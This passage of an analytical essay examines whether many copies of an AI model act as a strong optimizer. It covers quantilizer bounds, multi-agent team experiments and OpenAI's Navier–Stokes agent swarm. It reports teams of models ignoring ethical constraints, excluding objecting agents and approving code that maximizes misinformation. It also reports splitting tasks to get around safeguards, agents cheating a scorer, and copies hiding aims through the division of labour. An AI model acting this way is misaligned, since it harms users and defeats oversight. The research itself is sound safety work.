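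Picking one winner from a million independent attempts is safer in this respect. The team can choose a harmful plan only if at least one attempt produces it, so that choice is at most a million times as likely as under the baseline. Ten quantilizers that each handle one step can in principle raise the chance by a factor of $10^{20}$.

Harmful steps can rank highly without any copy intending harm. For example, ten copies might maintain the software a laboratory uses to run experiments. One widens a permission so that jobs stop failing, another turns off a log that slows down the disk, and a third puts a password in the shared folder so that the others can use it. A hurried engineer might do any one of these things, and each helps the copy with its own task, but together they could let an intruder in without a record. If every copy's score depends on how fast the whole project moves, such steps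 become even more attractive.

The tiny baseline also depends on the workers acting independently, which is doubtful for copies of one model. If ten copies get the same prompt and reason in the same way, then when one takes its harmful step, the others may too. With perfect correlation, all ten steps happen together one time in a hundred, and even a single quantilizer over the whole plan could raise that chance to 1.

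Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, studied a simple case of correlated choices. In each round, three or four language-model agents decided whether to request one unit of a shared resource that could serve only one or two requests. They could not communicate. If the agents had chosen independently at random, with odds set so that requests matched capacity on average, they would have exceeded it about 26% of the time with three agents and one unit, and 31% of the time with four agents and two units. In the 43 runs, groups of smaller models exceeded capacity 53.8% of the time and groups of larger models 72.5% of the time. Limiting each agent to one unit did not keep the groups within capacity.

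Mori and Johnson argue that the agents request and hold back together because they reason similarly about the same history. The scoring probably explains part of the result, because each agent earned points for its own correct guesses and lost the same amount whichever way it guessed wrong. With three agents and one unit, agents that each maximized their own score would settle on requesting half the time. They would then exceed the capacity half the time even if their choices were independent, because that is the chance that at least two of the three make a request. The runs were small, and Mori and Johnson say that the comparison between model sizes is not fully controlled.

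A single copy that makes many choices has the same problem as many copies that make one choice each. If it quantilizes every choice separately, the factors of $1/q$ multiply, so an assistant that makes thousands of choices in a week has no useful limit on its behavior over the whole week. MIRI reports that Taylor found ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and this multiplication is one reason to expect that. For games with many moves, Carey treated the agent's whole strategy as a single action, so the agent quantilizes only once.

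### Teams of models that behave well alone

The usual limit on today's language models, which are not quantilizers, is training that teaches each one to refuse harmful requests and to weigh other people's interests. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (2026), by Shen, Zhu and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tests whether that limit holds when several copies work as a team.

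The study used 12 tasks in which the most profitable answer conflicts with ethical behaviour. In ten of them, a consultancy had to advise a client. These ten were based on cases that US agencies had brought against companies, such as a bank that charged minority borrowers more. The other two tasks were to write software. One program recommends news articles, and the most viewed articles are often false. The other decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, when treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one.

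Shen and colleagues gave each task to a single agent and to a team built from the same model. The consultancy teams had managers, specialists and interns who emailed each other, while the software teams had a project manager who assigned tickets to programmers. To make the comparison fair, they gave the single consultant the same list of roles and told it to simulate a discussion among them. They also gave the single programmer more time.

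Each result received one score from 0 to 1 for business success and another for ethics. AI graders set the ethics score for consultancy proposals using Anthropic's published principles for Claude. In the software tasks, the ethics score depended on the share of false articles the software recommended or sepsis cases it missed. The table gives the average difference in scores between a team and a single agent for two versions of Claude.

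| Setting | Business score, Opus 4.1 | Ethics score, Opus 4.1 | Ethics score, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten consultancy tasks | +0.55 | −0.48 | −0.05 |
| News recommendations | +0.09 | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | −0.01 |

The ethics gap for Opus 4.1 is very large in the consultancy tasks and clear in the other two. Part of the gap arises because single agents refused more often, and a refusal gets a perfect ethics score. Removing every refusal reduced the gap from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the graders' original scale of 1 to 7. Shen and colleagues also asked people to rate 74 of the proposals by what would happen if someone carried them out, without telling them which system had written each one. People gave the single agents 0.72 on average and the teams 0.38, a smaller gap than the AI graders found on the same proposals (0.85 and 0.42). Only one person rated each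 proposal, so it is unknown how far different raters would agree.

Shen and colleagues read the transcripts and found two main causes. The first is that a manager split the task into smaller jobs, and the ethical constraint was lost whenever nobody wrote it into a job description. Agents with broad roles raised concerns, while agents with narrow jobs, such as making financial projections, contributed without considering the ethics.

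In one run of the news task, for example, an agent wrote documentation saying that the program would minimize misinformation, but another agent's ranking code put articles with high misinformation scores first. As a result, and seemingly without any agent intending it, 88% of the team's top 50 articles were false, compared with 20% for a single agent on the same task. The team's list also got 4.1 million views, while the single agent's got 2.7 million.

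The second cause is that agents with good judgment failed to correct the others. In the consultancies, agents who raised ethical objections got no answer, and the agents who wanted to proceed began leaving them out of their emails. Reviewers in the software teams tended to run the existing tests and approve. One programmer that had written a fairly balanced ranking method still approved a colleague's proposal that maximized misinformation.

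Shen and colleagues tried 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents and found that the team's structure had no strong effect. In the software tasks, teams of 2, 4 and 8 copies of Opus 4.1 all scored about 0.75 to 0.85 for ethics, compared with about 0.95 for one agent. With Opus 4.5, ethics scores fell as the team grew from one agent to eight.

The results for Opus 4.5 are encouraging, though, because two of the three gaps almost disappeared. Ethics scores for news recommendations also rose with the newer model, but they rose equally for single agents and teams, so that gap remained. Among models from other developers, GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics whether it worked alone or in a team, and GPT-5-mini often failed to send its emails in the right format, so its teams did worse at the business tasks too. The result therefore depends a good deal on the model.

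This is good evidence that training each copy to behave well does not guarantee that a team will. It is much weaker evidence that many copies amount to one strong optimizer. The agents had no long-term aims, and their profit goal came from the task. Their failures look like those of a badly run company, where information gets lost and people assume someone else is responsible. The teams also had at most 16 members and worked on short tasks, so the study can't show whether a large group would push towards an outcome that its developer opposed. Copies of a model with hidden aims might use the division of labour to hide what they are doing, or they might coordinate as badly as these agents did.

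Splitting a task can also be a deliberate way around limits. Shen and colleagues cite work by Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt, who showed that someone can get harmful results by dividing a job among models that are each safe. A team that decides how to split up its own work might produce harmful results in the same way by accident.

### Limits on the group as a whole

People who think an organization of bounded workers can stay bounded can reply that, if limits on the copies don't add up to a limit on the group, the developer can limit the group directly through its plan, budget or results.

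Quantilizing the whole plan would solve the problem of multiplying factors, but it would leave each copy in a large group very little room to select better options. A plan with $q = 0.01$ allows 6.6 bits of selection in total, however many copies carry it out. Split equally among ten copies, this lets each pick from the best 63% of its options. With a million copies, each could rule out only about the worst five in every million. The group would then behave almost the same as the baseline group.

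This could still be very useful if the baseline is good enough, since a million competent and trustworthy researchers would achieve a great deal without any extra optimization. But nobody has such a baseline. Developers have records of how individual people work, but no trusted organization has ever had a million members who share an archive and work at ten times human speed. Nobody could measure a joint probability of $10^{-20}$ either. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they act on, raises the more basic question of how anyone would estimate the expected error or choose an acceptable level of risk.

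Another problem is that, according to *Embedded Agency*, a quantilizer has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or creates new agents. MIRI answers that a quantilizer will avoid handing its decisions to a maximizer if doing so would be bizarre under the baseline. This is a reasonable answer for a system that looks for cancer treatments, but it works less well for AI research assistants, because building and training new agents is an ordinary part of their job.

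Budgets are easier to enforce. A developer can cap the total computing time, money and outside access that a team uses without understanding the team's plan. The cap has to apply to the total, as Mori and Johnson's agents show, and something outside the agents has to reject any request that would exceed it. The developer also has to control the agents' communication channels, since the OpenAI agents set up their own message board. But a budget limits optimization only loosely. In the recipe example, 100 tests yielded 33 bits when the work was divided up, while a million tests of whole recipes yielded only 20.

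Checking results can work well when someone can measure the harm. The news task's instructions set a limit of less than 5% misinformation, and the articles came with labels. An automatic check would have rejected both the team's final list, which had 88% misinformation, and the single agent's, which had 20%. When a harm needs ten separate steps, the checker has to see all ten together and recognise their combined effect. Shen and colleagues report that simple review steps did not close the gap, and they leave dedicated monitoring agents and limits on the whole organization to future work.

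Tests on small groups may also miss some failures. *Embedded Agency* describes four ways in which pursuing an imperfect measure goes wrong, which tend to appear one after another as optimization gets stronger. In the last, the search finds something that works against its makers, which may not happen until the search is powerful enough. A single quantilizer at $q = 0.01$ applies 6.6 bits, and ten working on separate parts of a plan can apply 66, so a developer who has tested only a single copy has no evidence about the stronger search.

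## Whether results keep improving as agents are added

Ten copies that each work on one part of a plan can apply far more selection than one copy can, but only if their work combines. During 2026 several groups of researchers tested this by giving teams of different sizes the same tasks. Their headline results seem to conflict, largely because they held different things equal, such as the number of agents, the hours, the tokens or the money. In one experiment five cooperating agents matched 33 agents working alone, while in another a group of helpers improved the result by one to five percentage points at up to 3.8 times the cost.

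### One hundred agents, divided three ways

In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), Wang, Chen and colleagues asked how best to use a fixed number of agents. They chose 12 tasks where a program can score any attempt, such as writing fast code for graphics chips, filling gaps in a formal proof and locating the source of polluted groundwater. Most of their agents ran on Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model. Each agent had its own workspace and 12 hours, or six on one cybersecurity task.

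A developer with 100 agents can run them all separately and keep the best result, which is best-of-N sampling with N = 100. It can also put all 100 on one team. Wang and colleagues proposed a middle option, running ten separate teams of ten and keeping the best team's result. Their teams had no roles and no manager. The members shared a forum where they could post notes or read each other's at any time.

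The table gives the expected scores on five of the tasks. Higher is better in every row, but the scales differ.

| Task | Best of 10 lone agents | One team of ten | Best of 100 lone agents | Best of ten teams of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling gaps in a formal proof (percentage filled) | 12.2 | 23.2 | 19.0 | 54.8 |
| Classifying the nodes of a network (0–100) | 69.1 | 79.0 | 81.5 | 95.1 |
| Running one layer of a neural network on a chip (runs per millisecond) | 11.2 | 13.1 | 11.8 | 16.5 |
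| Placing advertisements on a grid (0–100) | 74.5 | 74.3 | 77.3 | 77.8 |
| Generating text on a chip (tokens per millisecond) | 1.77 | 1.33 | 2.36 | 2.16 |

Ten teams of ten beat the best of 100 lone agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and scored 27% higher on average. On every task, the first 20 lone agents achieved between 60% and 94% of the gain that about 100 achieved. Teams had little room to improve on the advertisement task, because ten lone agents came within a few percent of the best score any method reached. On the text-generation task, almost every attempt failed and scored zero, so the agents had little worth sharing.

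Wang and colleagues tried single teams of up to 100 agents on four tasks. One team of 100 did worse than ten teams of ten on all four, by 8% to 30%, and on two of them it also scored below the best of 100 agents that never communicated. Scores fell on all four tasks as the team grew from 64 to 100. There were only one to five runs of each size because large teams needed so much compute (one team of 100 used 140 high-end chips for 12 hours on the neural-network task). I therefore trust the finding that ten small teams did better more than the exact size at which a team starts to get worse. On the neural-network task, two teams of 50 both reached the maximum score of 100, so the best size depends on the task.

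Teams with a manager did worse than both the forum teams and the lone agents at every budget on the three tasks that Wang and colleagues report. The manager assigned work to the other agents and collected their reports, and the workers could not read each other's notes. On the groundwater task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, below the forum teams' average of 76.5. The workers spent time waiting for the manager, and they learned of each other's discoveries only if the manager passed them on.

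### The best-of-N formula

Wang and colleagues explain these results with a simple statistical model. Suppose that the scores of separate attempts follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, a measure of how widely they spread. The expected best of $N$ attempts is then

$$\mu + \sigma a_N, \qquad a_N \approx \sqrt{2\ln N},$$

where $a_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With $B$ agents in teams of $k$, a developer gets $B/k$ attempts, so

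$$\text{expected best} \approx \mu_k + \sigma_k\sqrt{2\ln(B/k)}.$$

The mean $\mu_k$ is the result of a typical team of that size. The other term is the developer's gain from running several teams and keeping the best result. Lone agents give the most attempts but have a low mean. A single team of 100 is only one attempt, so the second term is zero because $\ln 1 = 0$, and making the team bigger helps only if it raises the mean.

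On the network task, lone agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, and teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. The exact value of $a_N$ is 2.51 for 100 attempts and 1.54 for ten. The expected best scores are therefore

$$52.1 + 11.8 \times 2.51 \approx 81.7 \quad\text{and}\quad 79.0 + 8.5 \times 1.54 \approx 92.1.$$

The measured values were 81.5 and 95.1. The square-root approximation gives 87.9 and 97.2, which are too high but in the right order.

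The luck term grows so slowly that making a tenth as many attempts lowers the expected best result only a little. If teams and lone agents have equal spreads, dividing 100 agents into teams of ten improves the expected best result when teamwork raises the mean by more than about one standard deviation. With 1,000 agents, the threshold falls to 0.73 standard deviations. On the network task, teamwork raised the mean by 2.3 of the lone agents' standard deviations.

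For 9 of the 12 tasks, the model correctly predicted whether teams would win. It fails where scores are far from normally distributed, as on the neural-network task, where the lone agents' scores cluster just below a ceiling of about 12 runs per millisecond. A normal distribution has no ceiling, so the model predicted that teams would gain 0.8%, but they gained 40%. The average team scored higher than any of 100 lone agents did in 12 hours, so the gain is hard to explain as teams having the same ability and just working faster.

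Giving each agent more time did not help much either. On the network task, lone agents averaged 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 after twelve. Teams of two averaged 57.4 after six hours, about the same as the better of two agents that worked separately (57.6), so at that size the benefit came from a second attempt. Teams of ten did better than separate attempts could explain.

### Equal time

Anthropic tested teams of up to 100 agents and found that the first ten brought the largest improvement, as it reported in the September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which covers the model's abilities and risks. Understanding AI describes a chart from these tests in which 100 agents were far ahead of teams of 10 and 30 after two hours, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time.

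Comparing teams after equal time favours the larger one because it uses more resources. One hundred agents working for two hours use 200 agent-hours, which would take ten agents 20 hours. As expected, the smaller teams started out behind, but they eventually reached the same level. This suggests that the other 90 agents made the work faster without improving the final result. It is probably the best evidence for Naam's view from a model close to the frontier, although it comes from one developer's tests.

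### Equal money

Commercial coding agents can now pass parts of a job to helper agents, called subagents. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) tests whether this is worth the price by having agents build whole programs. The tasks were 30 drawn at random from each of two benchmarks. One benchmark provides only a written specification, and the other also provides a working copy of the program that the agent can run but not read. The score is the share of hidden tests that the new program passes.

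An agent that could use up to 20 subagents scored about 1 to 5 points higher than one working alone, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. When Lyu and colleagues compared the two at equal cost, the lone agent did as well or better. This held across three generations of OpenAI's Sol models.

Teams seemed to help more on hard tasks, but a lone agent could get much of the same gain from a better prompt. On one task, rebuilding a database tool called atlas, a lone GPT-5.6 Sol agent stopped when its program passed 47% of the hidden tests, and with subagents it reached 77%. When Lyu and colleagues added a sentence telling the lone agent to try every feature of the original program before writing any code, it reached 75%. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 88% on its own, and subagents added only 2 points. The subagents had mostly made up for the older model's tendency to stop too early.

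Lyu and colleagues also kept agents working for up to 20 hours on three hard tasks. The teams overtook the lone agent late in these runs, even at equal cost, except where the team's code broke. One reason is that a lone agent's conversation gets very long, and it starts making small edits to the same code without improving it, whereas a subagent begins with an empty conversation. When Lyu and colleagues gave the lone agent's code to a series of fresh agents, one at a time, those agents made faster early progress than the lone agent did by continuing its old conversation. So part of a team's benefit can come from starting new conversations, which a developer can do without running agents in parallel.

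*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026, mostly at the AI company Cohere) used all 200 tasks of the benchmark that provides a working copy. A lead agent divided the job among workers and combined their results. According to @IT's *GPT、Claude、Gemini「理想の上司」は？*, a Japanese trade article about the study, a lone GPT-5.6 Sol agent passed 52.1% of the tests and a team of Sol agents passed 61.8%. With more detailed instructions, the figures were 57.7% and 63.1%, which nearly halved the team's advantage. The teams cost three to seven times as much as one agent. Most also took longer, because the lead agent often had to wait for its workers.

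Their results on the number of workers are more useful because they separate kinds of work. Planners explore the original program before anyone writes code. With a Sol lead and workers from a much cheaper model, the score rose from 59.6% with two planners to 61.8% with 16. When the workers instead wrote or tested the code, the score improved up to four workers and then fell slightly. @IT reports that each planner ran the original program about seven times regardless of how many others there were, so more planners gave the lead more information. Extra programmers added no information, since each received a smaller piece of the same plan, and they left the lead with more files to fit together.

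Even for the planners, the gain was modest. Going from two to 16 added 2.2 points, or about 0.7 points per doubling.

Using the same benchmark and model, Samway and colleagues found that teams helped most on easy tasks, while Lyu and colleagues found that they helped mostly on hard ones. A possible reason is that their lone agents behaved differently. Samway and colleagues' lone agent took only about 20 actions per task, which may have left mistakes to fix even in easy programs. Different comparisons also help explain why Samway and colleagues' managed teams won while Wang and colleagues' managed teams lost. Samway and colleagues compared a team with one agent, while Wang and colleagues compared it with the same number of agents working separately and had a scorer pick the best result.

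Cheaper agents can sometimes replace a better model. A team of ten Qwen agents costs about as much as one or two GPT-5.6 Sol agents. Wang and colleagues compared the best of several such teams with the best of five Sol agents for the same money, and the teams won on four of eight tasks. On the formal proof they scored 52.0 against 47.9, although a single Sol agent did better than a single team. Repeating Sol's attempts helped little because its results varied little from one attempt to the next, so the spread in the formula was small.

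### Equal tokens

Teams generally use more tokens than a single agent, and this may account for most of their advantage. Lyu and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in its multi-agent research system's performance.

Researchers at Stanford gave single agents and teams the same amount of computing on two benchmarks of multi-step reasoning. They tested four models and five kinds of team, including debates and chains in which each agent passes its work to the next. According to The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute*, the single agent almost always did at least as well as any team. The researchers argue that every handover can lose information, while one agent keeps everything in a single line of reasoning. Teams did better when the researchers badly corrupted the input text, and they helped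 weaker models more than stronger ones.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, testing 260 combinations of model, benchmark and design with computing, tools and prompts standardized. The five designs were a single agent, a set of agents working independently, a team with a central coordinator, a team whose members talk to each other directly, and a mixture of the last two. Coordination brought diminishing returns once a single agent was good enough at the task. It also added overhead on tasks that need many tools, and agents in teams without central checking tended to spread each other's errors.

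Other experiments also found that teams add less when a single agent is already strong. Wang and colleagues repeated eight of their tasks with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a stronger model than Qwen3.8-27B. Teams won at every budget on three tasks, tied on three, and trailed by about a point on the formal proof, where they had won most clearly with Qwen. On the cybersecurity task, the lone agents led until both methods reached the maximum score. Lyu and colleagues also saw the gain from teams shrink from one Sol generation to the next. So on work that one of Amodei's research assistants can already do well, a team will probably add little besides speed. It is harder to say what a team adds on work that one assistant cannot do.

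### A game that only teams finished

In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026), Park, Kontonis and colleagues at Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley report the clearest case of a team doing what its members could not do alone. Their main test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of small grid games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules, the goal and the controls. Each game has six to ten levels. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 because it rarely finishes any of the games, which left room to measure improvement.

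Park and colleagues compared teams of three and five agents with the same number of independent agents. Each agent got a limited number of actions per level, and a game counted as solved if any member cleared every level. Averaged over 25 games, the solve rate was 4.6% for teams of three and 1.4% for three independent agents. It was 8.0% for teams of five and 2.2% for five independent agents. Matching the teams' solve rates would have taken 13 independent agents for the team of three and 33 for the team of five.

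One game, LP85, accounts for much of the difference. Sonnet 4.6 failed to finish it in all 64 attempts alone, but teams of five finished it in 65% of their 20 attempts. A lone agent might still succeed occasionally, but if it did so more than about 4.6% of the time, there would be less than a 5% chance of 64 failures in a row. Even at that rate, five independent agents would succeed only about a fifth of the time, so the teams' result is very unlikely to be luck.

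To illustrate the reason with invented numbers, suppose a game has eight levels and an agent has an even chance of solving each one.

- A lone agent finishes all eight with probability $0.5^8$, or about 0.4%.
- Five lone agents, of whom only one has to finish, succeed about 2% of the time.
- In a team of five that shares every solution, the team gets through a level if any member solves it, which has a probability of $1 - 0.5^5$, or 97%. All eight levels then take $0.97^8$, which is about 78%.

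Matching that team would take about 380 independent agents. Working as a team has the same effect as dividing the training recipe into parts, because the members keep each other's partial successes. Park and colleagues call this *verified progress sharing*. It depends on the agents knowing when a step has succeeded, which they can tell in a game because they move to the next level.

The teams' advantage remained when Park and colleagues counted tokens. By the end the teams had used nearly twice as many tokens as the independent agents, but they needed fewer to reach any given solve rate above 1%. Independent agents did better only when each was limited to about 400,000 output tokens or fewer. The Stanford result, which seems to contradict this, came from text reasoning problems, where no scorer checks an agent's intermediate steps. Similarly, on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks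 with unreliable feedback, Park and colleagues found that a team of two did no better than two separate attempts.

Anthropic tested cooperation on a task closer to real work by giving 45 agents a shared forum and the same instruction to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. It compared them with its usual method of running agents separately. According to Park and colleagues' summary, the cooperating agents found more vulnerabilities, but they also used more tokens and searched more widely. In the areas that both groups searched, they used about the same number of tokens per vulnerability, so the test did not show that cooperating made the agents more efficient.

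Two longer tasks are more like research than the games are. Park and colleagues had four agents spend up to 72 hours writing a program that packs irregular shapes into the smallest possible rectangle. The team using Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.922 out of 1, while the best run by an agent working alone scored 0.893 and the best published result was 0.894. They also asked four GPT-5.6 Sol agents to make the smallest program that recognizes handwritten digits with at least 99.4% accuracy. After 96 hours the team's program was 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the independent agents and 2,461 for the best human solution that Park and colleagues knew of. Agents used pieces of each other's work, including ideas from approaches that had failed.

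I think these results refute the strongest form of the claim that more copies only add speed, but they don't show that enough copies can do anything. No team of five ever finished any of 21 of the 25 games, presumably because those games have steps that no copy of Sonnet 4.6 could find. Park and colleagues note that GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, now succeeds easily on the benchmark. On these games a better model helped far more than a better team, as the commenter who compared GPT-4 with ten copies of GPT-3 would have expected.

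### Why large teams stall

Some of the loss comes from duplicated work. Suppose there are 50 approaches worth trying and each agent independently picks one at random. Ten agents will cover about nine approaches, and 100 agents will cover about 43. Another 900 agents can add only the remaining seven. If the agents told each other their choices, 50 of them could cover every approach.

Agents can learn to coordinate without a manager. On the groundwater task, after one of Wang and colleagues' agents began announcing its experiments before running them, 88% of its teammates started doing the same. Park and colleagues instead required each agent to claim a numbered slot and declare an approach different from those already claimed. But no rule can increase the number of good approaches to a problem. If there are 50, the 51st agent has to repeat one, find a weaker one or split one into smaller pieces.

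A second difficulty is that agents converge on one idea, and communication makes this worse. In one of Wang and colleagues' runs, six of eight teammates resubmitted another agent's new best solution within ten minutes. Agents agreed with a named teammate more than three times as often as they disagreed. This is useful in a small team, where everybody can continue from the best result so far, but in a large team it means that dozens of agents are improving one solution while nobody looks for a different kind. Wang and colleagues point to similar findings about people, where dense communication spreads good solutions quickly but ends the search early, and where splitting an organization into separate groups preserves variety. Ten teams of ten preserve variety among agents in the same way, because one team's bad idea can't spread to the other nine.

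Agents also give too much weight to the majority. Researchers at Emory and Stanford found that teams failed to match their most able member even when told who the expert was. According to Infobae's *Los equipos de agentes de IA logran más resultados que uno solo* (2026), the teams tended to average the expert's opinion with everyone else's, and larger teams did this more. A reliable scorer prevents some of this, because agents can see whose solution is better. Park and colleagues told their agents to adopt another's approach only after seeing a clearly better result, and to keep one meaningful variation of their own. They tested at most five agents, so we do not know whether these instructions would keep 100 agents from converging on the same approach.

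Each member also has more to read as the team grows. If every member writes 30 notes of 200 tokens, each has 54,000 tokens of others' notes to read in a team of ten, 594,000 in a team of 100, and about 6 billion in a team of a million. The team's total reading grows with the square of its size. Wang and colleagues' largest forums held thousands of posts, and their index listed only the newest 100 titles along with any the agent had not read. Crowding in the forum may explain some of the decline between 64 and 100 members, and a better forum might raise the limit.

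The obvious remedy is to have an agent summarize, which brings back managers. Genewein and colleagues thought an AI manager could talk to everyone, but in Wang and colleagues' test a manager of nine workers was already a bottleneck. That manager was a small model that had to handle every message itself, and a more capable one might cope better. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that using an AI manager solves the problem.

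### From a hundred agents to a million

No controlled experiment described here used more than 100 agents on one team, so the results only show how returns change up to that size. Within that range, they are fairly consistent. When agents can check their progress, teams of five or ten achieve results that separate attempts do not. In a simple forum, adding agents stops helping somewhere between a handful and a hundred members, and it becomes better to start another team.

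The formula is unreliable for a million agents. On the network task, it gives an expected best score of about 109 if they work alone and about 116 if they work as 100,000 teams of ten (arithmetic), but the maximum score is 100. On the neural-network task, which has no fixed maximum, it gives about 20 runs per millisecond for 100,000 teams of ten, compared with the 16.5 that ten teams achieved (arithmetic). Ten thousand times as many agents would therefore make the code about a fifth faster. Even that estimate assumes that scores follow a normal distribution far into the tail, and the ten or eleven teams that Wang and colleagues had for each task are too few to show what the best of 100,000 would look like.

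The tests also organized agents only through forums or under a single lead, and nobody trained the Qwen agents to work in these teams. In Trammell's terms, the tests measured how many agents today's parallelization technology can absorb. That number, like Ord's λ, can rise as developers learn to run teams and to train models for them. A developer might also spread a million agents across so many different problems that the stall at 50 or 100 members would hardly matter.

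Scoring is another limit. Wang and colleagues point out that without a verifier, picking the best team would itself be a problem. Agents can also fool a verifier. Some runs on the two chip tasks cheated the scorer in a known way, and Wang and colleagues had to exclude those runs. A million attempts would probably turn up more such tricks than a hundred would.

The experiments do give developers a reason to test teams before releasing a model. On the cybersecurity task, where scores run from 0 to 16, a single Qwen agent averaged 3.75, a team of ten averaged 5.4, and the best of ten teams reached 7.0. Wang and colleagues warn that tests of single agents may understate what a model can do when other people use it.

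## What the largest groups of agents have achieved

The controlled experiments stop at 100 agents, but developers and scientists have run groups of a thousand, ten thousand or more. Their purpose was usually to get a result or demonstrate a system, so most of these runs have no smaller group or single agent for comparison. The agents shared one aim in some runs and each had its own job in others.

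### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years nobody could say whether a fluid obeying them can start out moving smoothly and reach unlimited speed in a finite time, a breakdown called a *singularity*. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof by its agents that a singularity can form when a smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest.

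OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) is the company's own account of the run. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the prize problems. They set agents to work on all the open prize problems and a few others, using an unreleased model that OpenAI considers significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, its flagship. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They worked in groups of different sizes and could message other agents in their group.

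OpenAI's staff then steered the effort in several steps:

1. They gave different groups different versions of the question, so that some tried to prove that fluid motion always stays smooth and others tried to prove that it can break down.
2. Nearly 100 agents, after about 50 hours, solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. The staff decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target, moved agents there from the other prize problems and showed them the Euler solution.
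3. When further training produced a better version of the model, they switched the agents to it.
4. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

The group that found the proof had received such ideas and ran about 10,000 agents at once. It finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

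The 10,000 agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion output tokens. That is an average of 270 messages and 13 million tokens per agent, or one message for every 48,000 tokens written. No agent could have followed the whole discussion, because at 200 tokens per message, reading it all would have meant 540 million tokens, about 40 times as many as the average agent wrote. Each agent must have worked from a small part of what the group knew, so the 10,000 probably behaved more like many overlapping teams than one team.

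For GPT-5, Epoch AI equated an hour of human work with 100,000 to 1 million tokens. At that rate, the run would equal 65 to 650 years of one person's full-time work (arithmetic). Nobody knows whether the rate, which comes from software tasks, holds for mathematics or for a better model. OpenAI executives told reporters that the cost was in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

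### How much the size contributed

OpenAI did not also run the problem with fewer agents, because running thousands is expensive. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said in September that he had no evidence that the proof needed 10,000 agents, and Understanding AI adds that 1,000 might have done nearly as well. Brown credited the model, saying, "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent."

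The Euler result supports him. Nearly 100 agents produced it, and the controlled experiments had already found that making teams larger stops helping at about that size. A smaller test also gives some support. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one model to work in teams of up to nine. A single agent that used the same number of tokens got about four fifths of the team's improvement, but by their estimate it took roughly three times as long.

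If all 10,000 agents had run for the whole 88 hours, they would have done about 100 years of single-agent work. But with Ord's λ of 0.5 to 0.7, 10,000 agents make progress only 100 to 630 times as fast as one, so by this calculation a lone agent would need between one and about six years to match them. Ord estimated λ for a different model, so these figures are only a guide. Brown may be right that the model deserves the credit, but the swarm could still be the reason the proof exists now, because OpenAI would have replaced the model several times before a lone agent finished.

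The run is weaker evidence that a group this large is reliable enough to count as a strong optimizer. OpenAI tried every open prize problem and then moved agents to the one that looked easiest after an early success. That was a sensible way to get a proof, but it doesn't provide a success rate. OpenAI's staff also did some of the optimizing when they chose the target and merged the groups' ideas. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as autonomous but working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

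Some of the credit may also belong to people outside OpenAI. The rumour concerned Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. According to *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), the two had spent almost a year on related problems, used Claude and Codex heavily, and had a breakthrough in mid-August. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on their Codex sessions and says he got no answer. In its announcement, OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. It cannot rule out that anonymized data from their use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely. It adds that the proofs differ greatly, and that the pair solved the Euler problem with an outside force while its agents solved it without one.

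### Checking the proof

Lean can confirm that each step of a formal proof follows from the ones before, but not that the formal proof matches the paper that people read. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed in October that the two do not match in this case. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a correct solution that differs from the written one. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. So the result is probably right, but two months after the announcement mathematicians were still trying to understand how it works.

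Checking was even slower for another prize problem. On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework physicists use to describe matter, has a sound mathematical basis. The proof is 1,147 pages long, and OpenAI is withholding it while five physicists judge whether it is correct. Groups of agents that work this fast will need people or programs that can judge their results. Mathematicians can check proofs with a program called Lean, but most fields have no comparable tool.

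### A colony that stalled

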